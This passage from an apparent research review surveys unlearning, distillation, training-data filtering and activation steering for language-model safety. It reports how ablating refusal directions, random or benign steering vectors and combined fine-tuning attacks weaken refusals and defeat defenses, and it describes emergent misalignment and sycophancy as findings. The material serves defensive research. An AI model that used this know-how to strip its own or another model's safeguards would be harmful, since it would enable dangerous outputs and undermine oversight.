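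The direction came from questions about other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the missing facts. The unlearning had apparently added much the same "don't answer" signal regardless of the author or language.

The recovery figures are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength using the same questions on which they report the results. The models learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) may respond differently. Two unlearning methods other than DPO showed the same pattern.

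### Matching behavior is not enough

Unlearning may mostly add a block on top of intact knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better training target would solve this, using the best target possible, the outputs of a model that never had the knowledge.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. The same happened when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

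A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same oracle. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two copies had learned from the same teacher and behaved nearly the same, so no test of ordinary outputs could have told them apart. The difference in how quickly they relearned Korean must therefore come from what was in their weights at the start.

### Rebuilding a model without the knowledge

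Lee and colleagues used distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce another model's outputs, to make ordinary unlearning last. They applied an unlearning method to suppress a skill, then distilled the resulting model into one with random weights. The new model copied the behavior of the old one, including its lack of the suppressed skill, but had no hidden copy of that skill to recover. With all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, the new model relearned the skill more slowly than the model that had only been through unlearning. In some cases, it was almost as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

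The result depends on how well the first step, unlearning, works, because the new model can learn only from its teacher's outputs. On arithmetic, the teacher produced by RMU got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. Another method, which trains the model to give all answers similar probabilities on the unwanted task, produced a teacher that scored 80% and 1.3%. The model distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from this teacher.

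Distilling into a completely new model costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which only partly erases the old weights:

W_start = (1 − α)·W_unlearned + α·β·N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. When α is 0, nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1, the model starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α made relearning slower but required more repair, so a developer can choose how much repair to do in exchange for robustness.

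At its strongest setting on the small language and arithmetic models, UNDO was as robust as retraining with perfect data filtering and used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining needed. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training did. Testing that explanation would take more computing power, and for now the strongest evidence for UNDO comes from models with about 100 million parameters.

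Another approach is to control where the model stores unwanted knowledge as it trains. In gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024, cited in Lee et al.), the developer masks some of the training updates so that chosen data affects only a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part should then remove what the model learned from the data. This makes ablation much more promising, because the developer already knows where the knowledge is. However, the developer must plan the removal before training, and knowledge from unlabeled hazardous text could still end up elsewhere in the network.

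### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to avoid a hidden copy of the knowledge is never to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. The first passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which includes words such as "pathogen". This stage approved about 91% of documents. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document that contained two or more of the listed terms.

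Filtering lowered scores on questions about biological threats without measurably reducing unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues used versions of WMDP-Bio that are harder to answer by guessing from the options. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored at about chance.

The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the two defenses that O'Brien and colleagues applied after training. Those defenses were Circuit Breakers, which we compared earlier as a way to defend refusal, and a version strengthened with adversarial training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid both, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores. This is what we would expect if Circuit Breakers block knowledge that the filtered models never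 acquired.

The table compares how much retraining each approach withstood. The step counts come from different models and kinds of text, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Approach | Resistance to retraining | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Ten unrelated examples undo most of it | About one point on MMLU |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a new model | Close to perfect filtering in some 500-step tests | Training a new model |
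| UNDO at its strongest, small models | As good as perfect filtering | 60–80% of the computing power for retraining |
| UNDO on Gemma-2-2B | Slower relearning than with unlearning alone | 4.88% on MMLU |
| Filtering, 6.9-billion-parameter models | Up to 10,000 steps | Under 1% extra computing, but only in a new training run |

Filtering takes little extra compute only if a developer is about to train a model anyway. For a model that already exists, the realistic choices are to block the knowledge or spend the compute on distillation. The filtered models performed well below the best models of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether a much more capable model could work out some of the missing knowledge from what remained.

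O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information, on the theory that a model with wrong beliefs about biological threats would be harder to retrain than one with none. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous papers to be incorrect, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false papers to guess better on the tests, and that the errors were too inconsistent to form a coherent false belief.

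Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a research abstract containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this and made the filtered models more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on their activations. But no combination of these defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

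## Side effects of adding and ablating, measured side by side

The experiments so far used different tests for side effects, so they don't show whether adding a direction generally does more damage than ablating one. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tests on five steering methods, two that ablate a direction and three that add one.

One study steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward five goals: weakening refusal, reducing two kinds of hallucination and reducing two kinds of social bias. After each edit, the study ran tests from 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety, including areas unrelated to the goal. The paper calls unintended changes in those other areas "entanglement".

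### How the benchmark scores an edit

With each dataset scored from 0 to 1, the two measures are

effectiveness = average over target datasets of (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (score after − score before)²)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. When the goal is to weaken refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, so a higher number means a less safe model.

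Suppose an edit raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.80, while the score on one of four other datasets falls by 0.10 and the other three stay the same. The largest possible gain on the target was 0.40, so effectiveness is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. Entanglement is √(0.01 ÷ 4), or 0.05, and the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is 10.

Squaring gives more weight to large changes, so four drops of 0.05 would give the same entanglement as one drop of 0.10. An accidental improvement of 0.10 would also count as a side effect of the same size as a drop of 0.10.

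### Ablation leads on refusal, but not everywhere

The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement. DIM is ordinary directional ablation with a difference-in-means direction. ACE is the affine version, which moves activations to a reference average instead of zero. The other three methods add a direction.

| Goal and model | ACE (ablation) | DIM (ablation) | CAA (addition) | PCA (addition) | LAT (addition) |
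|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma | 5.96 | – | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Refusal, Llama | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Refusal, Qwen | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Bias, Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
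| Bias, Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Bias, Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

Ablation weakened refusal far more than addition did. Both ablation methods achieved more than half of the possible change on Llama and Qwen, while the addition methods mostly had ratios near or below zero. DIM has no refusal score on Gemma because Siu and colleagues filtered out directions that changed the output on harmless prompts too much, whatever the method, and none of DIM's candidates passed.

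For the other goals, the ranking of methods depended on the model. On hallucination, an addition method (PCA) did best on Llama and an ablation method (ACE) did best on Qwen, while no method worked on Gemma. On bias, LAT had the best ratio on Gemma and Qwen, and DIM had the best on Llama.

A ratio can also be high when an edit does little good but very little damage. No method achieved even 20% of the possible reduction in bias, so LAT's ratio of 8.37 on Qwen implies an entanglement of less than about 0.024.

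### Why the operation may not explain the difference

The five methods differ in much more than whether they add or ablate.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Where it applies the edit |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Difference in means | Every token, one layer |
| DIM | Difference in means | Every token, every layer |
| CAA | Difference in means on multiple-choice questions | Tokens after the instruction, one layer |
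| PCA | Direction along which the example activations vary most | Every token, one layer |
| LAT | Direction along which differences between random pairs of activations vary most | Every token, several layers |

No ablation method uses the same direction and location as an addition method, so the table of ratios can't isolate the effect of adding versus ablating. PCA may do badly on refusal because the direction of greatest variation isn't the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts. CAA's edit may be too narrow because it skips the instruction tokens.

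Additions and ablations also differ in strength. Siu and colleagues scale each direction to length one and try whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, so an addition moves an activation by at most three units at any layer. Ablation removes the activation's whole component along the direction, however large. The attempt to make a Llama model bring up the Eiffel Tower worked best with an addition around half the typical size of an activation, which can be far more than three units. Some of Siu and colleagues' additions may therefore have been too weak to change refusal.

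The refusal task also suits ablation because the aim is to remove a behavior. Siu and colleagues didn't test the opposite task, making models refuse more, because adding the refusal direction is known to make models refuse everything and the models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. They say their result is specific to the tasks they tested and is not a general claim about helpful and harmful steering.

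Arditi and colleagues still provide the cleaner comparison. They subtracted and ablated the same refusal direction and found that ablation affected the model's behavior on other text less. The benchmark results for refusal are consistent with theirs, but give no reason to expect the same for hallucination or bias.

### What changed and what didn't

Steering changed social behaviors and normative judgment most, whatever the goal. Social behaviors include sycophancy, favoring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation. Normative judgment covers everyday moral dilemmas and political opinions. Average entanglement in these areas was above 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2% in every case.

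The largest single drop was 76%, in a social behavior. Weakening refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations, and it lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. It made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements and much worse at moral dilemmas, but hardly changed Qwen on either measure.

Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the experiments, the shifts ranged from 28% toward the left to 25% toward the right. A developer who checked only one model could wrongly conclude that the edit shifts political answers in the same direction in other models.

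Adding different directions for the same goal can also have different side effects. On Llama, PCA and CAA both made the model invent fewer facts. But PCA made it contradict user-supplied texts less often, while CAA made it contradict them more often.

A developer who measured only MMLU would probably miss most of these changes, because MMLU resembles the benchmark's two reasoning tests, whose scores barely moved. The earlier sections relied heavily on MMLU, so some edits that seemed nearly harmless there may have had unmeasured social or moral side effects.

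Some of the contrast may come from the tests. The reasoning tests are multiple-choice, with about 450 to 500 questions each. The social behavior tests have only about 110 prompts each, and another model judges the replies, which are at most 64 tokens long. Small samples and free-form answers make scores less stable, but that instability can't explain a drop of 76%.

### Harmless directions that weaken refusal

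Adding a direction unrelated to safety can still weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found this with vectors for useful behaviors, such as following instructions or writing in JSON. The vectors came from harmless examples, but they made Llama and Gemma models answer harmful requests more often. When the vectors were combined with attacks that adapt to the model, the attack success rate reached 99% in the worst case.

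Adding random vectors can also make models answer harmful prompts. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues added random vectors to several open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and gave them 100 harmful prompts. The share they answered rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. Using SAE features instead raised it by only another 2 to 4 points, and some of the most effective features represented harmless concepts such as Portugal.

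Of 1,000 random directions, 387 led the model to answer at least five of the prompts, compared with 353 of 1,000 SAE features. A feature's meaning therefore explains little of the damage. A feature that weakened refusal on one prompt usually didn't weaken it on another, so a developer can't reliably list dangerous features in advance.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for a more predictable pattern by testing difference-in-means vectors for nine behaviors in six models with up to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined steering with simple jailbreak wording, the changes were much larger, ranging from a 50-point drop to a 57-point rise.

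Some of these effects are intuitive, such as the models complying more often when steered toward sycophancy. But steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain it?

Li and colleagues suspected that the vectors accidentally contained some of the refusal direction, with either a positive or a negative sign. For each vector v, they measured how much the attack success rate changed per unit of steering strength. They then fitted a line to predict this from the vector's overlap with the refusal direction r:

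change per unit of strength = c₀ + c₁ × cos(v, r)

The cosine is positive when a vector points partly toward refusal and negative when it points partly away. For Qwen 7B, under one type of attack, c₁ was about −125. So if one vector's cosine is 0.1 higher than another's, its expected change in success rate per unit of strength is 12.5 points lower.

Under that attack, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect in five of the six models. In the smallest model, there was no relationship under that attack, but there was one under the other attack and with plain requests. Each line is based on only nine vectors, but the pattern held across several models and types of prompt.

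To test whether the overlap causes the problem, Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each steering vector before adding it:

v' = v − r(r·v)

This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If the overlap were the whole explanation, the change should have nearly disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers turn what remains of the vector back into a change in refusal.

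The effect of random vectors on refusal is also hard to explain by overlap. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, yet more than a third of the random directions weakened refusal on at least five prompts. Overlap seems to be a useful warning sign, especially for vectors built from related behaviors, but an edit with no overlap isn't necessarily safe.

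General exam scores were a poor indicator of these changes. In Qwen 32B, steering changed the MMLU score by at most 1.5 points, while attack success changed by an average of 13 points under one jailbreak wording and 18 under the other. Li and colleagues conclude that steering preserves general ability, but their evidence is mixed. Llama 7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, and Qwen 7B's score changed by up to 12.3, mostly upward. Gemma 7B scored 22% even without steering, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the test.

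These results don't show that ablating a harmless direction would be safer than adding one, because Li and colleagues only added and subtracted vectors.

### Removing one dimension from the steering vector

One way to avoid side effects at deployment is to steer only during training. The remedies below keep the edit at deployment but change its direction, timing or form.

Two of the same researchers later looked for the part of a steering vector that causes the damage. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learn a single direction u for each steering vector, instead of assuming that the damage comes from the usual refusal direction. They then project u out and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

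They choose u by balancing three losses. The safety loss is high if the steered model becomes less likely to begin a refusal when it receives a harmful request. The effect loss is high if the repaired vector no longer produces the intended behavior. The false-refusal loss is high if the model becomes more likely to refuse harmless requests. The full problem is

minimize over u, maximize over p and q: safety loss + p × (effect loss − e) + q × (false-refusal loss − f)

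The limits e and f set how much of each side effect is acceptable, and p and q are penalties that can't be negative. Each penalty grows while its loss exceeds the limit, which pushes the search to reduce that loss. Once the loss is within the limit, the penalty shrinks and safety counts for more in the search.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three behaviors (accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness) with plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, three of which they had not used when learning u. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced unsafe answers, first on average and then in the worst combination of behavior and attack.

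| Edit | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the refusal direction. The repaired vectors also kept an average of 88% of their intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly over 100% in the other two models. The false refusal rate on harmless requests that sound suspicious was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's.

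The Llama results are more evidence against a simple overlap with refusal. If a vector only pointed away from refusal, subtracting it should make the model safer. But under one automated attack, adding the original vectors raised the success rate by 14 points, and subtracting them also raised it, by 13.

Both constraints were necessary. In a test on Llama, removing the constraint on false refusals raised the false refusal rate by 13 points. Removing both constraints raised it by 50 points, and the model refused so often that it no longer showed the intended behavior. A developer who looked only at safety would have chosen that version, which was the worst edit, because it had the lowest attack success rate.

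With the repaired vectors, two of the three models gave fewer unsafe answers than they did without steering. This isn't quite the same as removing a side effect, because the safety loss rewards extra refusal, so the search can find a vector that steers toward refusal as well as toward the intended behavior. The losses also don't cover sycophancy, moral judgment or political opinion, which changed most in *SteeringSafety*.

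### Steering only when a detector fires

Conditional steering applies the edit only when a detector flags the input, so inputs that don't need it can stay unchanged. Siu and colleagues tested a version that steers only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a stored vector exceeds a threshold.

Conditional steering was compared with two other settings, the standard one, which uses a filter that rejects edits with large effects on harmless prompts, and one with no filter. Dropping the filter made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective, but often more than doubled the entanglement. Conditional steering weakened refusal as much as unfiltered steering did, with entanglement close to the standard level. It was also usually the most effective setting against hallucination.

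Conditional steering did worse on bias because the detector fired too often. The bias questions looked much like the ordinary instructions the researchers used to calibrate the detector. A detector also can't prevent side effects on the inputs the edit is meant for. Even with conditional steering, reducing one kind of hallucination made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral dilemmas.

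Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a gate g between 0 and 1, which the model computes for each token at each steered layer:

h' = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

g = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

T is any steering edit. The weights w and the constant b come from a linear classifier trained to distinguish unwanted from neutral text. This gate can steer one word strongly and barely change the next, whereas the gated method for unanswerable questions sets its strength once per question.

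The gate makes subtraction behave more like ablation. In the worked example at the start, subtracting 3r turned (3, 4) into (0, 4), but it also pushed the unrelated input (0, 4) to (−3, 4). If the gate is 0.9 on the first input and 0.1 on the second, the results are (0.3, 4) and (−0.3, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4) for both.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to make models write less toxic text. To compare methods fairly, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of toxic output. The LinEAS method learns to rescale and shift each coordinate of the activation.

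| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Yes-or-no conditional steering | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with the gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gate reduced toxicity in every case without exceeding the limits. Yes-or-no conditional steering did better than plain CAA on the Qwen models but much worse on Gemma, so adding a detector doesn't always help.

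In a simpler demonstration, the researchers steered models away from bananas and then gave them an unrelated prompt, the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With plain CAA, the continuation was about programming. With the gate, the model continued the story, even though the steering strength was twice as high.

The gate works only as well as its linear classifier can detect unwanted content from activations. The limits in the toxicity comparison cover only fluency and MMLU, so they wouldn't rule out the kinds of side effect that *SteeringSafety* found to be largest.

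### Choosing the edit that disturbs other features least

Another approach is to treat side effects as a cost and find the cheapest edit that still achieves the goal. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do this with activations scaled to length one. Let h be the original activation, x the edited one, d the direction to strengthen and f some other feature. The edit changes the strength of f by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all the other features, with a weight w(f) for the importance of each, gives the collateral damage:

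damage = average of w(f) × (f·(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ = average of w(f) f fᵀ

The method minimizes damage over unit vectors x that satisfy d·x = α, where α is the desired alignment with d. The matrix Σ makes some changes count as more damaging than others. If Σ is the identity, all changes of the same size count as equally damaging, and the best edit simply rotates h toward d.

Suppose there are three dimensions, with d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.6. A change in the second coordinate has nine times the side effects of the same change in the third. The side effects of changing the first coordinate are the same for every allowed edit, so the table leaves them out.

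| Edit | Result | Damage in the other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rotation | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | 9 × 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.155 |
| Least-damage edit | about (0.60, 0.57, 0.56) | about 0.065 |

Both edits achieve the same alignment with d. The least-damage edit changes the second coordinate less and the third more, because changes to the third do less damage. This cuts the total damage by more than half.

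Nobody has a full list of a real model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over activations h from reference text. This penalizes changes more along directions in which the model's activations are usually large. The search for x takes several small steps along the set of allowed activations and slows the model by 0.9% to 4%.

The method was tested by weakening refusal in four models and measuring accuracy on short versions of six standard benchmarks. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with ordinary addition, but there was almost no gain over plain rotation. The table gives averages over the full range of steering strengths.

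| Model | Harmful requests answered, rotation (%) | Harmful requests answered, least damage (%) | Accuracy, rotation (%) | Accuracy, least damage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement over addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which plain rotation also does, and the weighting adds little on these tests.

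Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as their damage measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen 14B. But they got these data points by varying the steering strength, and stronger steering would tend to raise the damage measure and lower accuracy even if the measure's weighting were wrong.

The weighting also reflects what is common in the reference text, which may not be what a developer most wants to protect. A feature that matters only in rare situations, such as refusing a dangerous request, could get very little weight. A developer can raise w(f) for such a feature in the general formula, but the version Nguyen and colleagues recommend in practice doesn't identify individual features.

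## Adding or ablating an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Most of the edits described so far stay in place while people use the model. Developers can instead edit a model's activations only during fine-tuning, then release the model without the edit. Adding a trait to a running model produces more of it, but adding an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can leave the finished model with less of it, because training doesn't have to change the weights to produce what the edit already provides.

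The aim is to let a model learn one thing from its training data and not another. An extreme case of learning the wrong thing is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

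### Supplying a trait or blocking it

Preventative steering is activation addition during training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) credit the method to Chen and colleagues. They add a difference-in-means vector for the unwanted trait at one layer and every token, with a strength of 5, and remove it after training.

Inoculation prompting does the same thing with text. The developer begins every training example with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

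Riché and colleagues propose inoculation adapters, which use weights instead of a prompt or a vector. The developer first trains a LoRA adapter, a compact change to the weights, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. The developer then freezes this adapter and keeps it attached while training a second adapter on the task, using data that contain both the wanted and unwanted traits. The finished model includes only the second adapter.

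Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Riché and colleagues credit to Casademunt and colleagues, blocks the trait instead of supplying it. It ablates the directions of the unwanted concept throughout training. To find them, the original method compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and takes the directions along which the differences vary most. A person or another model then picks the ones that represent the unwanted concept.

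The projection also changes what the model can learn. Training adjusts weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each activation. If g is the gradient for the edited activation, the gradient for the original activation is g with the blocked directions projected out. If the blocked direction is (1, 0), as in the worked example at the start, and g is (−2, 1), the earlier layers receive (0, 1). The gradient therefore doesn't push them to write more or less of the trait along the blocked direction. Later layers can still write along it, unless the developer blocks it there too.

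### Explaining away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a mathematical argument for why supplying a trait can prevent a model from learning it. Training on preferences usually looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving far from the original model. If π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply, the best solution is

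π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how heavily training penalizes distance from the original model. This formula, an exponential tilt, multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with the reward.

A single reward usually combines several properties, such as helpfulness and politeness, and sometimes one that nobody meant to reward. If the properties are independent, the tilt splits into one factor for each:

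exp(r(x, y)/β) = c₁(x, y)^(1/β) × c₂(x, y)^(1/β) × …

where each c is a score for how strongly the reply shows one property. If a steering vector or a prompt already supplies the factor for an unwanted property, the weights don't need to learn it. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the property.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its replies, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 4. If β is 1 and flattering replies earn 1.39 more reward than others, the tilt multiplies the odds by exp(1.39), or about 4, and the trained model flatters the user in about half of its replies.

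Now suppose the developer adds a flattery vector during training that multiplies the odds of flattery by 4 on its own. With the vector, the model already flatters half the time, so training doesn't push the weights toward more flattery. Once the developer removes the vector, the rate goes back to 20%. The table shows the results for vectors of other strengths if the training target stays at 50%.

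| Vector's effect on the odds | Flattery with the vector, before training | Factor the weights must learn | Flattery after training, without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Multiplies by 2 | 33% | 2 | 33% |
| Multiplies by 4 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Multiplies by 8 | 67% | ½ | 11% |
| Divides by 2 | 11% | 8 | 67% |

If the vector is too weak, the model still learns some of the flattery, and if it is too strong, flattery falls below its original level. Steering against a trait during training makes the finished model show more of it, so a developer could strengthen a desired trait this way.

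The example assumes that the vector's effect on the odds stays constant throughout training and that flattery is independent of everything else the model is learning, but either assumption could be false for a real model.

Explaining away mainly cancels what the training would have added, so it does little about a trait the model already has. Bhalla and colleagues saw this when they tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B with reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward. The model was already quite sycophantic before preference training, which added only a little more. Reward shaping brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before preference training, and applying it more strongly lowered general accuracy without reducing sycophancy much further.

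This argument applies less well to ablation. Projecting out the flattery direction doesn't change the training replies, half of which flatter the user, so the model can still lower its loss by flattering more. It may learn to do so along directions that the projection doesn't cover, as Eid and colleagues argued can happen when a network keeps training after LEACE.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the idea by rewriting about 5% of the training examples to show one of five unwanted traits, such as overconfidence or bringing up goblins. In the goblin version, about half of the model's replies to one set of tasks mentioned goblins. Inoculation prompts, reward shaping and steering toward the trait during preference training all substantially reduced the traits, by amounts that varied between traits. They didn't test ablation, so this experiment supports supplying a trait but doesn't show that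 supplying it works better than ablating it.

### Comparing the methods on nine tasks

In June 2026, Riché and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of supplying and blocking an unwanted trait, using nine training setups and models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each setup teaches a wanted trait and an unwanted one in the same examples. In one, Qwen2.5-7B learns from dangerous advice about extreme sports translated into French. The aim is for it to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

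Teaching two traits together matters because a method that prevented all learning would also prevent the unwanted trait. To combine the nine setups, they put both traits on a common scale:

wanted = (score − score before training) ÷ (score after safe training − score before training)

unwanted = (score − score before training) ÷ (score after unprotected training − score before training)

Safe training uses data with only the wanted trait, and unprotected training uses the mixed data with no safeguard. If unprotected training raises misalignment from 0% to 40% and a method holds it to 10%, the unwanted score is 0.25. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1.

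On average, no other method did better than the inoculation adapters on one trait without doing worse on the other. The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than preventative steering or inoculation prompts. A second version has a gate that learns when to turn the inoculation adapter down. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. A third version also turns the task adapter down whenever it turns the inoculation adapter up. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as unprotected training and suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as preventative steering.

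Preventative steering and inoculation prompts were the best of the existing methods. Concept ablation fine-tuning and a penalty for changing the model's output on neutral text were both behind the adapters' frontier, and the penalty did worst overall. On average, the methods that supply the trait did better than concept ablation fine-tuning, which blocks it.

However, the confidence intervals are wide, and results varied a lot between setups. Riché and colleagues say the size of their method's advantage is uncertain. They were also testing their own method, although they took some care not to favor it. In four setups, they tried three versions each of preventative steering and inoculation prompting and reported the best, whereas they used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

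Ablation received less tuning than preventative steering. Riché and colleagues report one configuration, which ablates up to five directions at each of three layers and leaves a layer unedited if no direction there looked relevant enough. They also changed the original method by taking the directions from the inoculation adapter instead of from a model fine-tuned on the task. This isolates the unwanted trait, but the directions come from different text than the task data. With more tuning, ablation might have performed closer to preventative steering.

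The evidence that an adapter's content matters is stronger. When Riché and colleagues replaced the original adapter with a random one of the same size, the results were about the same as with unprotected training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but significantly less than the original adapter did. The plain and gated adapters also left replies about as coherent as safe training did, or more so.

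### Learning French from a cipher

One of the nine setups tests whether a model can learn French from examples that contain no readable French. Riché and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 50,000 replies that they had translated into French and then encoded. The cipher shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by an amount that depends on its position i in the word, counting from zero:

shift = (7 + i) mod 21

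The cipher moves the first letter forward 7 places, the second 8, and so on, wrapping around after z. "Bonjour" becomes "iwwtzge", where the first o becomes w and the second becomes z. The wanted trait is speaking correct French, with or without the cipher. The unwanted trait is the ability to write coherent answers in the cipher, in any language.

Without protection, the model slowly started to learn encoded French. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the decoded text was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000.

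Riché and colleagues trained the inoculation adapter on about 48,000 examples, from a different source, that showed only the cipher. With this adapter attached, the task adapter learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. Explaining away predicts this result, because the frozen adapter already accounted for the cipher and left mainly French to learn.

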